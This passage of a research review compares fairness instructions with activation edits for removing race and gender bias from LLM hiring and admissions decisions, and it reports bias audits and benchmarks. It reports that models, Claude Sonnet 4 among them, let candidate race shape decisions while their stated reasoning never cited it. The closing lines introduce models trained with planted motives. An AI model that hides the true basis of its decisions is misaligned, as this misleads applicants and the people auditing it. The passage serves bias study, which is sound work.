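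The edit partly worked on LLaMA in admissions but failed in hiring. Before averaging, LLaMA hired 83 per cent of applicants with Asian names and 50 per cent of those with white names. Afterwards it hired 20 per cent and 85 per cent respectively. The versions of each application differ only in the name, and averaging had made the contents of the subspace the same for all of them. Race, or something else about the names, must therefore have affected the decision through information in the model that the edit did not change.

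### Instructions in a realistic hiring prompt

Karvonen and Marks asked whether instructions that work on short scenarios survive in a prompt that looks more like a real hiring request. They took up to 120 real résumés of information technology workers, added names and pronouns suggesting a Black or white man or woman, and asked seven larger models whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions:

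- a short reminder that discrimination is illegal;
- a warning from Tamkin and colleagues' experiments, which forbids favouring disadvantaged groups as well as discriminating against them;
- a request to check for hidden assumptions, such as an unnecessary requirement that excludes a protected group;
- several paragraphs on the principles of fair hiring.

When the prompt contained little else, the instructions mostly worked. Averaged over the four instructions, each model's interview rates for Black and white candidates differed by at most 2 percentage points, though GPT-4o's interview rate was 3.8 points higher for women than for men.

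The researchers then added Meta's name, its office locations and text about its culture from its careers page. Mistral Small 24B selected Black candidates for interviews 11.6 percentage points more often than white candidates, and Gemma-3 12B did so 10.3 points more often. For the commercial models GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the gaps were between 6.6 and 8.9 points. In most cases the models also favored women over men, usually by a smaller margin. Details about General Motors or the software company Palantir produced gaps in the same direction.

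Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's language about people from all backgrounds caused the gaps, but the gaps stayed much the same after they deleted it.

Each of the four instructions produced the smallest racial gap for at least one of the seven models, so choosing a better one would not have been easy. The warning against favouritism in either direction left a gap of 4 points with Mistral, compared with 13 to 15 for the other three instructions. With Gemini, the same warning left a gap of 11 points, twice as large as the gap left by the request to check for hidden assumptions.

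When the commercial models had to write a sentence or two of reasoning before answering, the racial gap mostly disappeared, although GPT-4o's still averaged 3.8 percentage points. When the researchers also added a rule to accept only candidates in the top 10 per cent, gaps of 4.6 to 7.7 points returned. Percentage points can understate such gaps when few candidates are accepted. With one of the instructions, GPT-4o interviewed 12.6 per cent of Black candidates, twice the 6.3 per cent rate for white candidates.

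Karvonen and Marks searched the models' reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no mention of race or gender as a factor. They also found none in the reasoning of Claude Sonnet 4, which can reason at length before it answers, on the 63 résumés where its decision depended on the candidate's demographics. For example, Claude recommended interviewing Tamika Williams because skills from a military career were transferable, but rejected Todd Baker, who had the same résumé, partly because a military background might not suit a technology company.

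*Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (Ahsan and Wallace, 2025) reports a similar result from a medical experiment in which the researchers knew that race caused the change in the models' judgments. They strengthened a feature associated with Black patients inside two Gemma-2 models, and the share of patients judged to be at risk of becoming belligerent rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and by 80 in the larger. None of the models' explanations contained a term related to race.

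### Adding an edit to the instructions

Karvonen and Marks edited the four open-weight models (Mistral Small 24B, Gemma-2 27B and two sizes of Gemma-3). They found the directions for these edits using Tamkin and colleagues' short scenarios, which cover many kinds of decision and are unrelated to the résumés.

First, they ran each model on versions of the scenarios about white and Black people. They computed a race direction and a midpoint for every layer from the two groups' average activations, as described earlier, and did the same for gender with versions about men and women. Then, while the model read a résumé, they moved every token's activation at every layer to the midpoints along the race and gender directions.

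The edit computes the race and gender moves from the original activation and applies them together. This puts the activation exactly at both midpoints only if the race and gender directions are at right angles, which the procedure does not ensure. Suppose the two directions have a dot product of 0.1, and a candidate lies 4 units from the gender midpoint. The gender move then also shifts the candidate 0.4 units along the race direction, so the candidate's position along that direction retains a small trace of gender.

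The table shows each model's interview rate for Black candidates minus its rate for white candidates, in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions. Each cell gives this gap with instructions alone, then with instructions and the edit. A minus sign means that white candidates had the higher rate.

| Model | Meta details, race shown by name | Meta details, race shown by college | General Motors details and top-10-per-cent rule |
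|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 → −0.6 | 7.6 → −1.0 | 5.7 → 0.2 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 → 0.2 | 7.6 → −2.1 | 5.3 → −0.6 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8 → 0.5 | 2.6 → 1.0 | 2.5 → 0.0 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 → −0.5 | 2.3 → 0.3 | 5.3 → 0.5 |

In the college test, the résumés had no names but listed membership of an alumni technology network at Howard or Morehouse, or at Georgetown or Emory. The race directions came from scenarios that never used college affiliation as a cue, but the edit still removed most of the gap. Karvonen and Marks treat this as their best evidence that the models were reacting to race rather than to the colleges' prestige.

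They describe the remaining bias as typically under 1 per cent and always below 2.5 per cent. These figures are averages over the four instructions, so a gap favouring one group cancels a gap favouring the other. Counting each instruction separately gives 80 results across the models, settings and attributes. The gap was larger than 2.5 points in 56 of them with instructions alone and in 10 with the edit. The largest gap after the edit was a 5.4-point advantage for women in Gemma-3 12B, up from 3.6 points with the same instruction before the edit. This is a net difference of 12 interviews among 222 pairs, so chance may account for part of it. The edit is a large improvement, but an employer who picks one prompt and one model can't count on a gap below 2.5 points.

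Even a gap of zero could hide individual decisions that changed in opposite directions, which BiasScore would have counted.

### What else the edit changed

An employer also needs the edited model to still judge résumés well. Karvonen and Marks tested general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of school and university subjects. Gemma-3 12B's score fell the most after the edit, by 3.71 points, from 73.19 to 69.48 per cent. The larger Gemma-3 dropped 1.11 points from 77.29, Gemma-2 27B dropped 0.48 from 75.67, and Mistral dropped 0.10 from 79.92.

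The interview rates show the side effects more directly. With simple prompts, the edit changed no model's average rate by more than 1.8 percentage points. With Meta's details, it raised Gemma-3 12B's rate from 53.5 to 67.0 per cent and lowered Mistral's from 39.7 to 32.9 per cent. Karvonen and Marks attribute these changes mainly to the correction of bias, but the edit also seems to have made Gemma-3 12B more lenient and Mistral stricter. If it had only made the models treat both groups alike, one would expect each model's new rate to fall between its old rates for white and Black candidates. Gemma-3 12B's new rate is above both of its old rates (48 per cent for white candidates and 59 per cent for Black candidates), and Mistral's is slightly below both of its old rates (34 and 46 per cent).

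Gemma-3 12B did not come close to following the top-10-per-cent rule, recommending 59 per cent of candidates before the edit and 74 per cent after it. The experiment does not measure whether the models picked the better candidates, because nobody had rated the résumés.

### The missing condition

A complete comparison has four conditions: no remedy, an instruction, an edit, and both together. Karvonen and Marks tested only an instruction alone and an instruction with an edit. Their prompt template has a slot for an anti-bias instruction, and their appendices list the same four instructions for every set of results, with or without the edit. The results support adding an edit to a prompt that already asks for fairness, but they do not establish that an edit would work alone or that it would work better than an instruction.

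The lack of a condition without any remedy also matters, because the instructions may have caused some of the bias. All the gaps favoured Black and female candidates, as one would expect if reminders about discrimination led a model to favour groups that often suffer from it. Karvonen and Marks considered a version of this explanation when they deleted Meta's language about diversity, but they left the instructions in place. Gaps in this direction can arise without such instructions, since the uninstructed models in Gerszberg and colleagues' audit favoured women. How much bias the instructions added or removed in these prompts is unknown.

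Nguyen and Tan tested no remedy, an instruction alone and an edit alone, but not the two remedies together. They report the same baseline score for both remedies (13.54 for Gemma in admissions), so they apparently applied the edits to prompts with no fairness sentence. The two studies together cover all four conditions, but they use different models, tasks and measures, so their results can't be combined directly.

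Both studies also cover a narrow range of cases. Karvonen and Marks used two racial groups and two genders, with one direction for each attribute. A midpoint between the Black and white averages does not show where an Asian or Latino candidate's representation should be. Their prompts included information about company culture, but most lacked the detailed job description that a real screener would have.

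### Later comparisons

Neither study appears to have been replicated, but later experiments have tested instructions and edits separately. The closest is *DSO* (Monteiro Paes, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025). The researchers showed models a picture of a man and a picture of a woman who appeared to have the same occupation, and asked which one to hire for it. A fair model would choose each about half the time. For each occupation, the researchers took the absolute difference between the rates of stereotypical and counter-stereotypical choices, then averaged these differences across occupations. A model that chose the man as the doctor 70 per cent of the time would have a difference of 40 percentage points for doctors.

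In one condition, the researchers added a sentence to the prompt telling the model that it was an unbiased person who did not discriminate. In others, they edited activations and left the prompt unchanged. One of these editing methods, contrastive steering, adds the difference between average activations for stereotypical and counter-stereotypical answers. The researchers' own method, direct steering optimization (DSO), learns small adjustments to many individual numbers in the activations by trial and error, rewarding the model when it departs from its usual stereotype.

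| Model | No remedy | Instruction | Contrastive steering | DSO at full strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 31.2 | 31.9 | 29.3 | 13.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 23.9 | 26.9 | 35.5 | 9.1 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 28.8 | 31.8 | 43.0 | 15.6 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 36.7 | 41.1 | 65.4 | 19.8 |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 19.7 | 11.5 | 12.2 | 9.0 |

The instruction helped only Llama. On a second set of images, it left Llama with a smaller gap than DSO did (8.4 points compared with 12.4). But it made Llama worse at choosing the right person when the two people had different occupations. Accuracy fell from 93.7 to 87.2 per cent with the instruction, and to 93.0 per cent with DSO.

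This experiment includes the edit-only condition that Karvonen and Marks lack, and it shows that an edit can work without an instruction. It also shows that the kind of edit matters more than the choice between editing and instructing. Contrastive steering nearly doubled the gap in Gemma-3 12B because it pushes all decisions in the same direction. Before steering, the model's stereotyped choices for some occupations and counter-stereotyped choices for others almost cancelled out, and steering made the choices more lopsided.

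The comparison favored DSO. Monteiro Paes and colleagues trained it on 600 examples to reduce the same quantity they later measured, while the instruction was a single sentence taken from earlier work. A fairer test would use the same 600 examples to search for the best instruction. They also did not test affine editing, so these results do not show that moving activations to a midpoint works on its own.

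In medicine, the advantage of editing shrank as the task became more realistic. Ahsan and Wallace asked Gemma-2 models to invent patients with a given condition. In the smaller model, 88 per cent of the invented patients with cocaine abuse were Black. An instruction to avoid stereotypes reduced the share to 64 per cent, and deleting the internal feature most associated with Black patients reduced it to 46 per cent. Deleting the feature worked less well when the models had to assess patients from clinical notes. Ahsan and Wallace leave open whether it has any advantage over careful prompting in such tasks.

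All the models in these comparisons date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may follow instructions better. *RupeeBias* (2026) audited the economic guidance that models give to people in India, and found that a fairness instruction reduced demographic differences in salary estimates for most of the newer models it tested. However, the instruction made almost no difference to DeepSeek V3.2 in English, and it increased bias in GLM 5.1 in both English and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Instructions can therefore also backfire in models with more than two billion parameters. The audit did not test any edits.

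### Whether an edit carries over to new prompts

The main argument for editing is that a model represents race in much the same way wherever it comes up, so that one edit covers every prompt. Nguyen and Tan tested this by learning a race subspace from one kind of application and using it on another. Their results for Gemma are mixed:

- From admissions to hiring, averaging cut the score from 7.28 to 2.67 and barely changed the acceptance rate. But deleting 500 random dimensions also cut it, to 3.95, so less of the improvement may be due to race than it seems.
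- From applications written as a paragraph to applications written as a bulleted list, averaging made Gemma reject nearly everyone. The acceptance rate fell from 41 to 4 per cent.
- From lists to paragraphs, averaging did work, cutting the score from 10.94 to 6.44 with little change in the acceptance rate.
- From applications where only the name suggests race to applications that state it, averaging cut the score from 22.32 to 4.83. Averaging the whole activation did about as well, at 5.05.

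No transfer worked for LLaMA. When the researchers applied its admissions subspace to hiring, it accepted every applicant.

The failure on bulleted lists may not be due to layout alone, because the two prompts also differed in content. The paragraph version included an instruction to be very selective and gave an acceptance rate of 1 per cent, while the list version included an instruction to consider carefully and gave a rate of 20 per cent. The average content that the edit inserted may have carried some influence from the stricter prompt. If layout alone caused the failure, it would be damaging, since a change of layout should not alter what a name suggests.

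Karvonen and Marks knew of these results and chose their directions from unrelated scenarios partly to test whether their edit would transfer. It transferred to real résumés, to prompts with details about either Meta or General Motors, and from names to colleges. Several differences between the studies could explain why it transferred.

Their models have 12 to 27 billion parameters, while Nguyen and Tan's have 2 or 3 billion. A larger model may have a more general representation of race, and Nguyen and Tan attribute LLaMA's poor results to its weaker representation. But size cannot be the whole explanation, because LLaMA is the larger of the two models Nguyen and Tan tested.

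The edits also differ in how many tokens and layers they change. Nguyen and Tan edit only the last token at one layer, so later layers can still draw information about the name from earlier tokens. In a control on the admissions task, they replaced Gemma's entire activation at that point with the average over a batch, which removes everything specific to the applicant, including the contents of the race subspace. The BiasScore fell only from 13.54 to 11.94, and white applicants kept a 13-point advantage over Black ones, which suggests that information about the name came in again from other tokens. Editing every token and layer prevents this, at least along the edited directions.

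A third difference is how much each edit removes. A 500-dimensional subspace trained to reproduce decisions under one prompt can encode much more information other than race, such as how strict the prompt is, than a single direction can. However, a single direction may miss part of the concept. *Fair on the Surface?* (2026) reports that, in models that recommend products or content, projecting out a gender direction reliably reduced bias in the activations, but that this direction was not the only cause of the differences in output.

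The texts used to find the directions may matter just as much. Nguyen and Tan trained each subspace on a single template, while Tamkin and colleagues' scenarios cover dozens of kinds of decisions. Averaging over those scenarios should cancel anything specific to one kind. Monteiro Paes and colleagues later found that DSO kept working on four rewordings of the prompt in the one model where they tried this, which suggests that transfer is possible under some conditions.

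Nobody appears to have separated these explanations. One could do this by applying both edits to the same model and varying the number of layers, the number of dimensions and the variety of the texts one at a time. Until then, an employer who changes the model, the layout of the applications or the wording of the prompt would have to repeat the paired audit, whether they use an edit or an instruction.

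## General benchmarks and the cost to other abilities

Few experiments compare instructions and edits on decisions about people, but many compare them on general benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with fixed scoring. The results seem to conflict. Written prompts beat every kind of steering in the original experiments on AxBench, a large test of steering, but steering has beaten a written instruction on tests of social bias. Part of the explanation is that adding a topic to a text is a different task from preventing a name from influencing a decision.

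### AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, gave two Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, everyday requests and tried to make the replies include an unrelated concept. If the concept is the Golden Gate Bridge and the user asks how to cook rice, a good reply explains how and also mentions the bridge. They tested 500 concepts at each of two layers in each model.

For the prompting condition, another language model wrote a prompt for each concept. For most of the edits, the researchers found a steering direction for each concept using 144 short texts, half of which contained the concept. Because steering has no effect when it is too weak and makes the text incoherent when it is too strong, they tried 14 strengths for each concept on five requests and scored the best one on five other requests.

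A language model acting as judge rated each reply 0, 1 or 2 on three points: how well it included the concept, how well it answered the request, and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/request + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but a zero on any of the three makes the whole score zero. A helpful, fluent reply that leaves out the bridge therefore scores zero, the same as an incoherent one.

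Prompting averaged 0.894. Fine-tuning, which trains the model or small additions to it, averaged between 0.62 and 0.74, depending on the technique. The best steering method, which learns its direction from example replies, reached 0.543. Steering by adding the difference between group means scored 0.239, and steering with features from sparse autoencoders scored 0.165.

The gap between prompting and steering was much wider in the larger model. Prompting's score rose from about 0.7 in Gemma-2-2B to about 1.07 in Gemma-2-9B, while the best steering method did no better in the larger model. This fits the observation that prompting improves as models get better at following instructions.

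A direction that detects a concept well may still work poorly for steering a model towards it. Wu and colleagues also tested whether each method could distinguish texts that contain a concept from texts that don't. The difference in means ranked a text with the concept above one without it 94 per cent of the time, slightly more often than a prompted model did. A linear probe detected concepts as well as the difference in means did, but steering with the probe's direction scored only 0.098.

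### Replies to AxBench

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that the sparse autoencoders did badly partly because their features were poorly labeled. An autoencoder's features come without names, and AxBench's labels came from an automatic pipeline that often picked out particular words rather than broader ideas. Jørgensen and Hansen used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their own posts. They looked for features that were active in posts with a given tag and inactive in others, and kept the 50 best matches for each site.

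With these features, steering Gemma-2-9B came close to the scores that Wu and colleagues had reported for LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning. Prompting still scored higher, and its score also rose, possibly because tags such as "baseball" are simpler than the original concepts. The method also selects the concepts that its features match best, whereas AxBench sets the concepts in advance. The gap between steering and prompting mostly closed on the rating for including the concept, so most of the remaining difference in overall score must have come from fluency or from failing to answer the request. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and think it is more useful for research than for products.

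Prompts work well, so *Steer Like the LLM* examines how they change a model's activations. The researchers took replies that a model had written under a prompt encouraging flattery, ran the model on them with and without the prompt, and subtracted one set of activations from the other at each token. The prompt had changed the activations strongly at some tokens and very little at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same amount at every token.

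They then built an edit that sets its strength separately for each token:

a′ = a + α · max(0, w·a + b) · z

Here a is the token's activation, z is the concept direction and α is the overall strength of the edit. The weights w and the number b determine which tokens the edit affects. In the version that did best on AxBench, training adjusts w, b and z at every layer to bring the edited activations as close as possible to those the prompt produces.

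| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 | Wu and colleagues |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.641 | 0.602 | Wu and colleagues |
| Best steering method in the original test | 0.509 | 0.630 | Wu and colleagues |
| Difference in means | 0.178 | 0.322 | Wu and colleagues |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.151 | 0.191 | Wu and colleagues |
| Imitating prompts, same strength at every token | 0.783 | 1.053 | *Steer Like the LLM* |
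| Imitating prompts, separate strength for each token | 0.871 | 1.120 | *Steer Like the LLM* |

These scores are for the concepts that Wu and colleagues tested at layer 20 of each model. The new edit scored higher than prompting in both models, though in the smaller model its replies were noticeably less relevant to the request. Varying the strength by token accounts for only a small part of the improvement. In Gemma-2-9B, an edit with the same strength at every token scored 1.053 when the researchers trained it at every layer to imitate a prompt. When they edited only one layer, the fixed-strength and varying-strength versions both scored 0.90. Imitating the prompt's internal effects and editing many layers seem to matter more.

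Prompts and edits also worked well together. On a test of formatting instructions, prompting alone succeeded in 85.7 per cent of cases with Gemma-2-9B, and adding a single-layer edit raised this to 93.1 per cent. With Mistral 7B, the edit raised the success rate from 61.8 to 85.5 per cent, but a rating of the text's coherence fell from 81.5 to 75.5. These gains support Karvonen and Marks's choice to add an edit to an instruction.

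Another reply concerns the quality of the direction. If most of the example texts about a concept also happen to be about sport, the difference in means will contain some sport. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, remove such accidental content by comparing the target concept with many others. They compute

A = S(target) − r × (average S of the other concepts)

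where S measures how strongly a group's activations vary in each direction around a common centre, and r sets how heavily to penalise variation in the other groups. The leading eigenvectors of A are directions in which the target varies a lot and the other concepts vary little. The method keeps only the part of the steering vector that lies along these directions.

To test this, they selected training texts so that about 90 per cent came from one cluster of topics. The unfiltered vector's steering score on AxBench then fell from 0.565 to 0.306, while the filtered vector still scored 0.543. The same problem affects attempts to remove a factor. If a gender direction comes from biographies in which most of the women are nurses, it will also partly encode nursing, and an edit along it will blur information about nursing experience.

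Even with filtering, steering scored lower than prompting on AxBench (0.78 against 0.97 in Llama-3.1-8B, for example). Xenos and colleagues' prompt was a short template telling the model to focus on incorporating the concept, so prompting can beat steering on this test without elaborate wording. Their steering did better than prompting on truthfulness, personality and emotion in all three models they tested, but they tuned each vector's settings by cross-validation on the evaluation prompts and did not tune the instruction comparably.

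The steering method of Xenos and colleagues also kept working in long conversations. They had Qwen3-8B continue a conversation for 20 turns with either a system prompt (an instruction that applies to the whole conversation) or steering. The share of replies that were fluent and included the concept fell from 91 to 71 per cent with the system prompt and from 93 to 80 per cent with their method. With simple difference-in-means steering, it fell from 36 to 10 per cent as the model began to repeat itself. The test covered only five concepts, so their method's final 9-point lead over the system prompt is uncertain. This kind of decline might affect an assistant that works with a recruiter all day, but it would not affect a model that reads one résumé and answers yes or no.

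### Benchmarks of social bias

Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2025) found the opposite ranking in *Shifting Perspectives*, when they tested ways of reducing stereotypes in Mistral 7B Instruct, a 2023 model. Their main benchmark, BBQ, consists of multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups. In one, police stop a car carrying David Li and Timothy Schneider for speeding, and the model has to say who was driving. The right answer is "Can't answer" because the text doesn't identify the driver, but the unedited model chose David Li. The text does contain the answer in half of the full benchmark's questions.

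The researchers made a separate steering vector for each of eight kinds of bias, such as age, race and religion. For each vector, they used 300 pairs of prompts with the same question but different answers, one more stereotypical than the other. They found the main direction in which the activations differed within these pairs, and used other BBQ questions to choose the layer and strength.

They compared steering with three alternatives. The first was a one-sentence instruction to give fair, unbiased answers without stereotypes. The second was Self-Debias, in which the model writes several answers, judges whether each contains social bias and returns the first that passes. The third was LoRA fine-tuning on the same BBQ questions. The scores in the table are averages over the kinds of bias in each benchmark, and higher is better.

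| Benchmark | No remedy | Instruction | Self-Debias | Fine-tuning | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 52.1 | 61.1 | 55.4 | 58.4 | 65.0 |
| CLEAR-Bias | 68.5 | 73.7 | 70.1 | 70.7 | 76.8 |
| StereoSet | 70.6 | 67.3 | – | 79.4 | 71.6 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 50.7 | 34.4 | 41.0 | 27.3 | 46.8 |

Steering improved scores by 12.8 points on BBQ, 8.3 on CLEAR-Bias and 1 on StereoSet. On BBQ's questions about religion, steering scored 58.0, below prompting at 65.7 and Self-Debias at 62.0, although Siddique and colleagues write that it beat both in every case.

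StereoSet is a poor test of instructions. It measures how likely the model finds stereotyped sentences compared with others, and Siddique and colleagues suggest that mentioning bias in the prompt makes a biased sentence more likely to follow. CLEAR-Bias, which uses prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, is more informative because the researchers did not use it to make or tune the vectors. Steering beat the instruction by 3.2 points on CLEAR-Bias, almost as much as the 3.9 points on BBQ, so tuning on BBQ does not explain the whole advantage.

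### Biases in judgement

*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies another group of unwanted decision factors, the cognitive biases that psychologists have documented in people. For example, an irrelevant high number in a question may raise a model's estimate of how common a disease is, or a model may prefer whichever product comes first. It sorts these biases into four families and tests GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. The Llama and Qwen models are much larger than those in most steering experiments.

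Debiasing prompts had very different effects across the families. All three models chose the first option in opinion questions 77 to 79 per cent of the time, compared with about 37 per cent by chance. Prompting raised the score for ignoring an option's position by 40.5 percentage points, and accuracy on questions about social stereotypes by 5.9 points. It made almost no difference when the order or vividness of information influenced the model, and it lowered accuracy on probability and decision problems by 4.4 points.

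For steering, Huang and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts describing the same mental shortcut, one encouraging the model to trust it and the other to question it. They subtracted the difference between the two sets of activations while Llama and Qwen answered. They tested 31 strengths and three layers per model. The settings with the best trade-offs reduced the share of biased answers from roughly 50 to 36 per cent, a relative reduction of 26 to 32 per cent across the models.

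Control tests cast doubt on the explanation. Random directions also reduced bias, and the learned directions did only 1.6 per cent better. A direction from one family worked about as well on the other families, lowering the share of biased answers by 13 percentage points, against 14 in its own. Huang and colleagues conclude that the learned directions capture something broad about bias. But almost any change of the right size may disrupt the response patterns that the test counts as bias. If so, the experiment does not show that the learned directions identified and removed a particular factor.

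### Adding a concept and removing a factor

AxBench measures how well a method adds a concept to a reply. Perfectly erasing gender would not change a reply about cooking rice, so it would score zero. The test also favors prompting, because developers train models to follow requests about what to write, and mentioning a bridge is an easy one. But to follow an instruction to ignore a name, a model must avoid using something it has already read, and its reply may not show whether it did.

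Adding a concept requires choosing a strength, and there is no natural stopping point. Affine concept editing has a fixed target, the midpoint, and leaves a token that is already there unchanged, so the criticism that steering pushes every token equally does not apply to it. The poor AxBench score of the difference in means is also not evidence against erasure, because erasure removes that difference instead of adding it.

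The bias benchmarks do not measure removal well either. Steering on BBQ pushes the model towards less stereotypical answers but does not make it treat David Li and Timothy Schneider alike, and a single accuracy figure can't show whether the model treats them alike. One CLEAR-Bias question asks whether a gay couple or a straight couple made wedding guests uncomfortable, and offers only those two answers. The benchmark counts non-stereotypical answers, so a model that always blamed the straight couple would score perfectly on such questions, even though a paired audit would show that it was strongly biased.

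The strength of the competing prompts also differed. On AxBench, a language model wrote a separate prompt for each concept. In the Mistral test, steering had 300 training pairs and a validation set for each kind of bias, while prompting used one generic, untuned sentence for all of them. Using the same examples to search for a better sentence could shrink or eliminate steering's lead of 3 or 4 points. Mistral 7B is also a weak model by current standards, and results on AxBench suggest that prompting gains more than steering as models improve.

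An experiment on logic comes closer to removing a factor from a decision. In *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a conclusion follows from two premises. Only the form of the argument should matter, but the models' answers also depend on whether the conclusion sounds true. Models tend to accept invalid arguments with believable conclusions, such as "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers", and to reject valid arguments with unbelievable ones, such as "All things that have fins live in the desert; dolphins have fins; therefore dolphins live in the desert".

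The researchers made a copy of each argument with letters in place of the nouns, so that nothing in it could sound true or false. They then trained small networks to predict activations like those of the abstract copy from the original argument's activations. While the model reads a new argument, the edit blends the networks' predictions into the model's activations at several layers.

Their score multiplies overall accuracy by one minus the accuracy gap between cases where logic and plausibility agree and cases where they conflict. A model that is right 95 per cent of the time when they agree and 65 per cent when they conflict, and so 80 per cent overall, scores 80 × (1 − 0.30) = 56. Across six models, the English average was 58.1 with no remedy, 72.0 when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and 97.0 with the edit. The edit also helped in nine other languages, though its networks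 had trained only on English. The average rose from 47.8 to 85.6 in languages such as French and Chinese, and from 52.0 to 68.4 in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu.

The edit appears to do more than remove plausibility. If that were all it did, the models should be about as accurate on the edited arguments as on the abstract ones, but in English they were 4 to 17 per cent more accurate. This is probably because the training used the right answers. Each network learned to move valid arguments towards valid abstract examples and invalid arguments towards invalid ones, so it could learn to recognise validity. An employer does not have a set of right answers about who deserves an interview. The prompt for step-by-step reasoning also had no comparable training.

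### What edits cost

Any remedy may damage abilities unrelated to the factor. Researchers usually check for this with a general exam such as MMLU. The edit in the hiring experiments lowered MMLU scores by 0.1 to 3.7 points, and Siddique and colleagues' steering lowered them by 3.9. These averages are only a rough guide to whether a model still judges résumés well. Similarly, the drop in profession accuracy after nonlinear erasure is only a rough guide to what else an eraser removes.

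The damage from steering depends heavily on its strength. On AxBench, stronger steering always made replies answer the request less well, whichever method produced the direction. On BBQ's validation questions, accuracy improved up to a strength of 1.6 and then fell, which suggests that stronger steering interfered with the model's ability to answer the question at all.

Steering also harms other abilities much more in some models than in others. Huang and colleagues measured the effects of their steering on 25 benchmarks of other abilities, including medicine, reasoning and safety. At the strengths that best reduced bias, Llama-3.3-70B lost less than 1 point on average. Qwen2.5-72B also lost little when steering targeted stereotypes or a preference for the first option, but it lost 10.8 points when steering targeted the form of information and 19.0 when it targeted errors of judgement. Debiasing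 prompts also backfired on errors of judgement, so neither method worked well on them for Qwen.

An edit can reduce one bias and increase another. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) asked Gemma-2-9B to match names and professions with races or genders, and professions with levels of education. They wanted to remove stereotypes, such as assigning a race to "engineer", while keeping legitimate abilities, such as recognising that a name is common among Hispanic people. They switched off up to 100 sparse autoencoder features per layer, selected either for their influence on the answer or for their correlation with a group.

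In their best result, switching off the features that most influenced answers about names brought the races assigned to professions 34 per cent closer to an equal split, on a standard measure of the difference between distributions. Accuracy at recognising the race associated with a name fell only from 94.9 to 92.9 per cent. The races assigned to engineers and sheriffs moved much closer to an equal split, but those assigned to janitors and carpenters moved further from one. Switching off only the features that both selection methods had chosen nearly doubled the overall bias.

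Another side effect was that editing one attribute could change another. Switching off the features that influenced answers about gender and professions reduced gender bias by about 3.5 per cent but moved the model's answers about education 34 per cent further from US employment statistics. When the researchers targeted education directly with the same method, this error grew by 75.5 per cent, because the model began to give "Bachelor's degree" for almost every profession. Selecting features by correlation instead reduced the error by about 31 per cent. Someone making the edit would have had to test both methods to know which to use.

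Shan and Mueller also checked whether the edited model still gave usable answers. Perplexity, which here mainly reflects untidy formatting, rose by about 30 per cent on average when they selected features by influence and by 4 per cent when they selected them by correlation. The largest rise was 70.5 per cent, for gender and professions. For races and professions, only 73.6 per cent of answers used a permitted label, averaged across selection methods. The researchers discarded invalid answers before measuring bias, but an employer who received one would need another way to assess the applicant.

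The layout of the answer also mattered. When the label came before the word instead of after it, switching off influential features made the text tidier but reduced bias much less. Nguyen and Tan had seen a similar problem when an edit made for paragraphs failed on bulleted lists.

A factor that is irrelevant to one decision may be essential to another. Maraia and colleagues' edit makes a model rely less on what words mean. On a multilingual version of MMLU, it did more harm to factual subjects such as geography and biology than to algebra and formal logic, and the harm depended on the strength of the edit. Perplexity on ordinary text rose by no more than about 5 per cent at the strengths that worked best for logic, but by more than 10 per cent at the highest strengths. Removing gender could cause the same problem, because gender should not affect a hiring decision but often matters in a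 medical diagnosis. The remedy in both cases is to use the edit only for decisions that the factor should not affect.

### What instructions cost

Instructions can damage other abilities too, though researchers measure this less often. In the test on Mistral 7B, the single sentence about fairness reduced MMLU accuracy from 50.7 to 34.4 per cent, four times the loss from steering, even though it was unrelated to subjects such as history and chemistry. Because the researchers scored the text the model wrote, some of the loss may come from answers that hedged or ignored the format, but a user would lose those answers as well. The drop was probably this large because the model was sensitive to wording, and a newer model might lose much less.

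The other benchmarks contain smaller examples. In Xenos and colleagues' test of truthfulness, Gemma-2-9B scored 79.5 with no remedy, 71.9 with a prompt and 92.2 with their steering. The score is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, so a prompt that makes a model more cautious can lower it. In the tests of formatting instructions in *Steer Like the LLM*, adding the instruction lowered the coherence ratings of all four models by 1.8 to 9 points.

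For hiring, a change in the number of people accepted matters more than the model's benchmark score. Nguyen and Tan's instructions and Karvonen and Marks's edits both shifted acceptance rates, so an employer needs to compare both the overall acceptance rate and the gap between groups before and after using either method.

Instructions also lengthen the prompt. If an employer puts 300 tokens of advice on fair hiring before a 1,000-token application, the model has 30 per cent more text to process. The extra computation can be much less if the advice always comes first, because the system can process it once and reuse the result. Moving activations to a midpoint takes little arithmetic for each token and layer. More elaborate edits lose this advantage. Maraia and colleagues' method, for example, must run the model over the whole input twice, once to work out the edit and once to apply it.

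## Experiments on models with planted motives

A motive is part of the model itself, whereas an applicant's race reaches a hiring model through the text of the application. If training has left a model inclined to recommend its developer's products, that inclination is in its weights, and the prompt may contain no word that an editor could swap.

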